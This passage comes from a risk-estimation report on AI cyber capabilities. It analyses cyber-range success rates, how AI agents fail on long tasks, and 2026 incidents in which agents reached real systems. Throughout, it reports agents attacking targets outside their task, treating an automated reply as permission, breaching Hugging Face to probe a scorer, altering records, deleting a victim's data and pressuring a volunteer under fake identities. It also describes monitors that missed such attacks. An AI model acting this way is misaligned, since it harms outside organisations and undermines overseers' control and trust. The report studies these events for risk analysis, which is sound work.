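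The improvement from three to six could be luck. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison for small samples, two equally good versions would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. AISI's results for GPT-5.5 also moved slightly, from 2 successes in 10 in its first report, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, to 3 in 10 in May. Even 12 successes in 12 attempts do not prove that a model will almost always succeed, because a model with a 78% chance of success on each attempt would manage that about one time in twenty.

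On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and both Astra models always succeeded, a contrast that chance can't explain. Independent steps could produce a similar jump, so the contrast doesn't establish a common factor, meaning one improvement that helps at every step. For example, raising the success rate at each step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of finishing a 32-step attack from 3% to 72%. A single obstacle that only the Astra models could pass would have the same effect.

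AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. This is an example of experts underestimating a capability, but it is only one forecast, and it became news because it was wrong.

Other tests show a smaller advance. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models attacked real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the hardest group.

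### Do long tasks fail like chains of short ones?

Another way to test independence is to compare success on tasks of different lengths. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI system has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a human would need for the task. A task is then a chain with one stage per minute, and every stage has the same conditional probability. If T is the length at which the system succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is:

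P(success) = 2^(−t/T)

If T is the length of task that a system completes half the time, it has an 80% chance of completing a task of length t = T × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32 T. A system that completes half of ten-hour tasks should therefore complete 80% of tasks that take about 3.2 hours.

Ord tested the model on software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, and found a good fit. However, METR's original figures for a later AI system, Claude Opus 4.5, do not fit the model. The task length was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.09.

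Multiplying success rates from short tests can underestimate how often a model completes a longer task. A task of 4 hours 49 minutes is as long as 10.7 tasks of 27 minutes. If the model has an 80% chance of completing each 27-minute task, multiplying those chances gives a 9% chance of completing the longer one, while METR's measured figure is 50%.

Differences between tasks can act as a common factor that explains this, even if each task has a constant failure rate. Suppose that 30% of tasks suit the system badly and have a T of 20 minutes, while the other 70% have a T of ten hours. The system would then complete 80% of tasks that take 26 minutes and 50% of those that take 4 hours 51 minutes, which almost exactly matches METR's figures. The badly suited tasks cause most of the failures at short lengths. At longer lengths the system already fails nearly all of them, so the overall completion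 rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that the failure rate was probably not constant. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him that the rate falls as a task continues, so systems do better on long tasks than the original model predicts and worse on short ones. The rate can fall even if a system does not become more reliable as it works. In the example with two kinds of task, no task gets easier, but easy tasks make up a growing share of those that have not yet failed.

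Hamilton used a Weibull curve, which adds one number, κ, to Ord's formula:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/T)^κ)

A κ of 1 gives Ord's constant rate, and a lower κ means the failure rate falls over time. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive model based on this work, gives κ values of about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading AI systems and 0.37 for humans.

| Assumption | Length at 80% divided by length at 50% |
|---|---|
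| Constant failure rate, all tasks alike | 0.32 |
| Falling failure rate, κ = 0.9 | 0.28 |
| Falling failure rate, κ = 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Constant failure rate, two kinds of task | 0.09 |
| METR's original figures for Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.09 |

METR's choice of curve may account for some of the remaining difference. METR fits a logistic curve to a system's results on tasks of all lengths and reads both figures off that curve, rather than testing the system on many tasks of exactly 27 minutes. The odds of failure at length t are (t/T)^b, where T is the length at which the system succeeds half the time and b controls how quickly failures increase with length. Success at 80% means odds of failure of 1 to 4, so the length for 80% success is 0.25^(1/b) times T. METR's figures imply a b of about 0.58.

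On short tasks, the odds of failure grow in nearly the same way under a Weibull curve as under a logistic curve, with κ in place of b. If most of the tasks are short, the fitted b will be close to κ. A constant failure rate would then give a ratio of 0.25 instead of 0.32, and a κ of 0.6 would give 0.10 instead of 0.15. Fitting a logistic curve can therefore exaggerate the departure from Ord's model, but it can't by itself lower the ratio from 0.32 to 0.09.

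Multiplying success rates can also give an estimate that is too high. AISI's collection of separate hacking tasks includes six that would take an expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under a tight token limit, and the sixth every time without the limit. But it finished the 20-hour Last Ones range in only 3 of 10 attempts, although treating the range as two or three such tasks in a row would predict almost certain success. The separate tasks test particular skills, while an attacker on the range also has to plan across many machines and use what it learned earlier. Multiplying the success rates for individual skills leaves out the work of connecting them.

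### Attacks that nobody requested

A model can also attack a target that nobody told it to attack. AISI tested for this in simulations before the release of GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In 29.2% of runs, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack, which tampers with software that other people use, against targets outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the filters designed to block such behaviour, and the simulations involved no live systems. In a separate test that July, however, AISI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real organisations.

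GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. The model still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated target outside that scope.

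Astra is also much better than Sol at hacking, so these results may mean that capability and willingness increase together, in which case simply multiplying the probabilities would give too low an estimate. But a completed attack requires both, so a difference in skill alone could produce different completion rates. For example, if each model tried in 40% of runs, and Astra succeeded in 73% of its tries and Sol in 16%, the completion rates would be 29% and 6%. AISI did find that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often, which suggests that skill is not the whole explanation.

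OpenAI's own test ranked the models in the opposite order. OpenAI gave them difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the permitted targets. Without the safeguards used in the released product, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

OpenAI based that test on an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that the company may have trained away specific kinds of bad behaviour without fixing their cause. Its evidence is that Astra's advantage over Sol shrinks to a factor of two or three in realistic work settings. Such training would reconcile the two results, but so would other differences between the tests, such as how clearly the limits were stated in each.

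An analyst who wants one number for Sol's willingness could choose anything from 6.3% to 48%, depending on the test, though the tests count different things. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports a third figure, from AISI's ordinary hacking tests, where Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs by taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach its goal. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7.8%, and every model that AISI tested did so at least sometimes.

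Comparing two models isn't enough to show whether capability and willingness are related. If the traits were unrelated, the more capable model would still be the more willing one half the time. Including GPT-5.5 gives three models in the expected order, which would happen by chance one time in six. All three come from one company, which may have changed many things in their training besides capability. A better study would include models from several developers and record attempts separately from successes.

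The answer would greatly change the estimate in the common-factor example. The estimated chance of mass harm was 2.8% when strong systems had harmful goals five times as often as weak ones, and 0.47% when they had them a third as often. AISI's completion rates differ by a factor of 4.6, close to the first case, while OpenAI's test points towards the second. Neither test measured harmful goals as the running example defines them, because a model may attack an outside target to complete its task without having decided to disrupt a public service.

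According to AISI, the main limitation of its simulations is that a model may behave differently when it notices signs that its environment isn't real. It might attack because it believes no one can be hurt, or hold back because it suspects a test.

### What the ranges leave out

The success rates on these ranges correspond most closely to capability, the second stage of the running example. If an analyst replaced that stage's invented 50% with nearly 100% because of the Astra results, the product would roughly double, from 0.18% to about 0.36%. The common factor would probably raise the figures for the later stages too.

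In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the model starts with access to the network. In Zero Energy, AISI intended the models to break in from outside, but a set-up mistake started them further inside than planned, though without login details. They could skip part of the planned chain, so their perfect record does not show how often they would have succeeded from the intended starting point.

The first two ranges had no defenders and did not penalize a model for setting off an alert. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who cautioned that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

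Even slightly vigilant defenders could greatly reduce the chance that a long attack succeeds. If they had a 1% chance of stopping the attacker at each of 32 steps, independently of everything else, the newer Mythos Preview's 60% success rate would fall to 43%. With a 5% chance at each step, it would fall to 12%. The reduction could be larger for a model that succeeds through repeated attempts, because each failed attempt gives defenders another chance to notice it.

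Cooling Tower simulates a control system, so completing it doesn't show what would happen to real machinery or how quickly engineers could restore a service. Cyber ranges also don't measure deaths or financial losses. The last stage of the running example therefore remains untested.

Other features of the tests make the results too low. AISI says better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could improve performance, and Haigh notes that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. But AISI also switched off the models' safeguards and some protections built into Windows, both of which would make a real attack harder.

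AISI plans to test the next version of Zero Energy from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Dividing the success rate from outside by the rate from inside would give a rough estimate of how often a model can get in. The estimate would be exact only if a model that broke in by itself were as likely to finish as one that started inside. These chances may differ because a model that breaks in has already used part of its budget but has also learned something about the network.

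## Incidents in which AI agents reached real systems

During 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations that nobody had told them to attack, usually during a test that had gone wrong. On a cyber range, by contrast, testers choose the target and tell the model to attack it. None of the cases below caused mass harm, but they are the best evidence of how the stages combine outside a simulation. They also cast doubt on whether the first stage, harmful goals, is necessary.

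### What the agents reached

The largest case began in July 2026, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on its servers and moved further into its network. These details come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees and a contractor wrote after six days at OpenAI.

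OpenAI says the models that breached Hugging Face's systems were running with reduced safeguards. The models also got into accounts at four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several warning signs in the weeks before the breach.

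The attack prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs that broke into three organisations. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the test's fictional target and reached a database of customer or production records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

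AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used fake identities to pressure a volunteer to accept the code, but the volunteer refused.

The case closest to a public service has the weakest evidence. A 2026 HuffPost Greece article, based partly on Reuters reporting, says that an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare system during an internal evaluation and reached non-public files. RAND lists health care as critical infrastructure, but reading files is very different from stopping payments or treatment.

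At least one more case has occurred since then. In October, the research company Trajectory Labs gave about 40 agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to give up. The agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and posed as its staff, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

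The table compares these cases with the first four stages of the running example. No case reached the fifth stage, success. Because no mass disruption followed, the oversight column shows only how long the activity lasted or who noticed it.

| Case | Plan to disrupt a service | Capability | Access | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | None found | Shown against a software company | Yes | About two days before Hugging Face cut them off |
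| Anthropic's models, four incidents | None found | Shown, mostly with basic techniques | Yes | At least two victims noticed nothing |
| AISI's agents | None found | Most serious attempts failed | To the internet, but not the software project | Up to three days before AISI stopped the runs |
| OpenAI's agent at Medicare | None reported | Enough to reach non-public files | Yes | Not reported |
| Trajectory Labs' agents at Epoch AI | None reported | Not shown | Attempted | Epoch AI noticed |

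### One faulty test can supply several stages

Anthropic's four incidents had a common cause, so they are not independent events. The same outside company built all the tests, and in each one the models were told that they had no internet access when they did. They could therefore reach real targets and had a reason to treat them as part of the exercise. The usual safeguards were off because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the supply chain for tests rather than four separate model failures.

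Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but withdrew this judgement after a longer investigation. It now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

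The same bias could weaken oversight. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. That monitor's average failure rate would therefore understate its chance of missing a reckless attack. Other monitors would have caught the Mythos 5 incident.

Impossible tasks are another shared cause. At OpenAI, the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that an error in ExploitGym had made unsolvable. Some of AISI's instructions wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed, although agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. When the permitted route is closed, a persistent system has a reason to try others. If the test also has internet access and weak monitoring, most of the stages in a chain are in place at once.

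Suppose one run in 1,000 has a faulty set-up. In such a run, each of three things has a 50% chance of happening: the model attacks something outside its task, it can reach the internet, and nobody is watching. In every other run, each has a 0.1% chance. If the three are independent within each kind of run, they all occur together in about one run in 8,000. Multiplying their overall frequencies, about 0.15% each, would give about one in 300 million. A rare shared fault can therefore account for almost all of the risk.

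### Is a harmful goal a required stage?

METR concluded that the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. But they assumed the scorer would check whether they had found the answers in the intended way, and they hoped records held by Hugging Face would show how to satisfy it. OpenAI had not implemented any such check. Few analysts would have listed this motive beforehand.

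The agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. It was unauthorised, but METR found no plan to disrupt a service. A Hugging Face employee who helped to investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Schneier (2026) calls such unsanctioned conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*.

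Some agents risked failing their assigned tasks to get information for the others. METR attributes the attack partly to a general inclination to help "peers", a goal nobody had given them. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

In the running example, logs of a system's plans and actions were supposed to settle whether it had a harmful goal, but such logs may also be unreliable. METR found that agents had altered some records in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. These alterations were small tests, apparently aimed at the scorer rather than at people, but METR could not rule out others. Anthropic regrets having made strong claims about what its models believed based only on what the models wrote.

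However, an agent pursuing another goal can cause harm without planning to, as two small incidents show. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack also describes an earlier incident in which agents compromised an internal software store and caused an outage. In the other incident, Opus 4.7 deleted records belonging to the company it attacked.

The estimate therefore needs a stage for harmful goals only if the event is defined as a deliberate attack by an AI system. If the definition covers any disruption that no person ordered, an AI system could also cause the event by pursuing an ordinary task in unauthorised ways.

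It is better to estimate one chain for AI systems that aim to disrupt infrastructure and another for those that only seek data. Broadening the first stage to "acts without permission against an infrastructure operator, for any reason" would average later probabilities that differ between the two. A system that only seeks data has a reason to keep the service running, so it may be harder to notice but less likely to cause an outage.

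In the running example, 10% of systems have harmful goals, and each of these has a 1.8% chance of causing mass harm in a year. The other 90% are nine times as numerous, so they would add just as much risk if each had a 0.2% chance. That could happen if 2% of them broke into an infrastructure operator in a year and one in ten of those break-ins caused mass harm by accident. The incidents make the 2% figure easier to believe, although they are little help in estimating the actual rate, and they provide no support for the one-in-ten figure.

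The one-in-ten figure is probably far too high for most targets. An agent that accidentally interferes with one company's systems is unlikely to black out a region, and grid-wide damage would require failures at many companies at once. Shared software is the most plausible exception, because it can run on systems the agent did not select. Mythos 5's package ran on 15 such systems, and the agent obtained the credentials of a security company it had not identified.

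### How likely are accidents?

For *The Big One*, Axios asked seven former officials and security experts about a major AI-enabled cyberattack. They tended to think that accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack, partly because states expect the United States to retaliate. If they are right, an estimate whose first stage is a decision to attack leaves out at least half of the combined probability of accidental escalation and a targeted attack.

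However, this comparison is mainly about states. People would order a state's targeted attack, so the experts' view does not show how accidents compare with deliberate attacks by an AI system. The experts also gave no probabilities, and seven people who tend to agree are weak evidence for a ratio.

Some accidental escalations would not count as AI-started either. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, worries that people will trust AI-generated information about an attack and feel confident enough to strike back. A person would then have ordered the disruption, even if an AI system's mistake had prompted it.

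### Intrusions at water and telecom companies

The clearest documented AI-assisted intrusion at a water or power operator took place in January 2026 at a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico. *AI in the Breach*, an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, describes an unknown human attacker who started the intrusion and used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to identify and target the utility's control systems.

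The attackers seriously compromised the utility's office network and then tried to enter the systems that run its equipment, according to Smart Water Magazine. VPNCentral's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems* reports that they did not get the access they sought and seemed to lack deep industrial expertise. In SaferAI's model of a small power company, the attack completed the step into the office network but not the step into the control systems. One failure is not enough to estimate how often attacks fail at that second step, particularly when the attackers use a more capable AI model.

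Telecommunications is also on RAND's list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes a person who directed an AI agent against a telecom provider and 13 organisations the provider hosted. The operator gave brief instructions and occasionally checked on progress. The agent got into the provider's network and reported reaching billing and patient records, but the researchers who found its files did not say whether they had confirmed its claims with any victim. The article describes data theft but no interruption of service.

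Attacks in which a person supplied the goal can help estimate the probabilities for the capability and access stages, because an AI system may have the same skills whoever gives the order, but not for the harmful-goals stage. News reports often call an attack "autonomous" whether a person or the AI started it, so the word may describe only how the attack proceeded.

### The runs that nobody counted

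Estimating a probability from incidents requires dividing their number by the number of occasions on which they could have happened. For Anthropic's models, the first review found six harmful runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The later search confirmed seven harmful runs in roughly 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. The number of harmful runs barely changed, but the apparent rate fell by a factor of about 3,000 because the second search included many transcripts from work unrelated to hacking.

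AISI's figures are far higher. AISI used Mythos 5 in 43 of its 122 runs, and the model behaved in unsanctioned ways in nine of those 43, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, or 3%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5 would be about 10 to 36%. But one agent left material that later agents found and used, so the nine runs provide less information than nine independent events would.

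These rates are all correct, but they measure different things. To estimate the chance of an incident in a test with internet access, a difficult task and no safeguards, an analyst would divide the number of incidents by the number of runs that met those conditions. Seven incidents would give a rate of 7% if only 100 of Anthropic's runs met them, or 0.07% if 10,000 did. To estimate a yearly risk, the analyst would also need to know how often those conditions arise in ordinary use.

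Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the Hugging Face attack, more than 90% took part in it, but at most a few percent of all the agents OpenAI had launched did so. The higher figure covers only agents that had already found the board, many of which had impossible tasks. These agents influenced one another, so their choices were not hundreds of independent trials.

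The number of incidents is uncertain too. OpenAI's agents used a German-language programming wiki as a message board for about two months before independent researchers reported it, according to Fortune (2026). According to a New York Times report relayed in Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026), at least four more OpenAI incidents involved government and university websites, and one of them began with a simple request to retrieve data. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major developers, The Decoder reports.

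Cases usually become public because something happened or because another case prompted someone to look. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure, and missed an incident in its first search. Blocked attempts become public less often, although The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes one in December. The estimated rate will be too low if incidents are missing and too high if uneventful runs are missing, and an analyst can't tell which error is larger without knowing how many of each are missing.

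HuffPost Greece reports that a hacker's AI agents tried more than 1,200 websites and broke into over 100, a rough success rate of about 8%. This rate helps estimate how often agents get into ordinary commercial sites, but it would be a poor guide to how often they could get into a power company's control systems. One of the affected companies said the attackers had reached only a secondary page of user manuals.

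### Which conditional probabilities change

The incidents are most useful for estimating the chance that a system acts without permission when it has a difficult task, an open internet connection and weakened safeguards. For some models in mid-2026, that chance was clearly not negligible. It can also change quickly. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

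For the access stage, these cases show that an AI system can reach real organisations once it tries, but most of the targets were not infrastructure operators. A faulty test often provided part of the route, so the results are not a reliable estimate of the chance that a system in ordinary use would get as far.

These incidents provide even less evidence about evading oversight, because the testers had removed some of the safeguards that a released model would have. Anthropic reports that its newer live monitors reliably catch the behaviour, and that filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents. Anthropic ran these tests itself, on attacks it already knew about, so the results might be different for a new kind of attack.

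The evidence does little to narrow down the probability that an AI system forms a plan to disrupt a public service. Investigators found no such plan in the cases they examined, but nobody knows how many other systems had the opportunity to form one, or whether it would have appeared in the reasoning logs.

The probability of mass harm after a successful intrusion is just as uncertain. Hugging Face, the four Anthropic incidents and Medicare make six known break-ins, none of which caused mass harm. Even if they were a random sample of break-ins at infrastructure operators, that record would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with any true chance up to 39%, including both the running example's 30% and one in a million.
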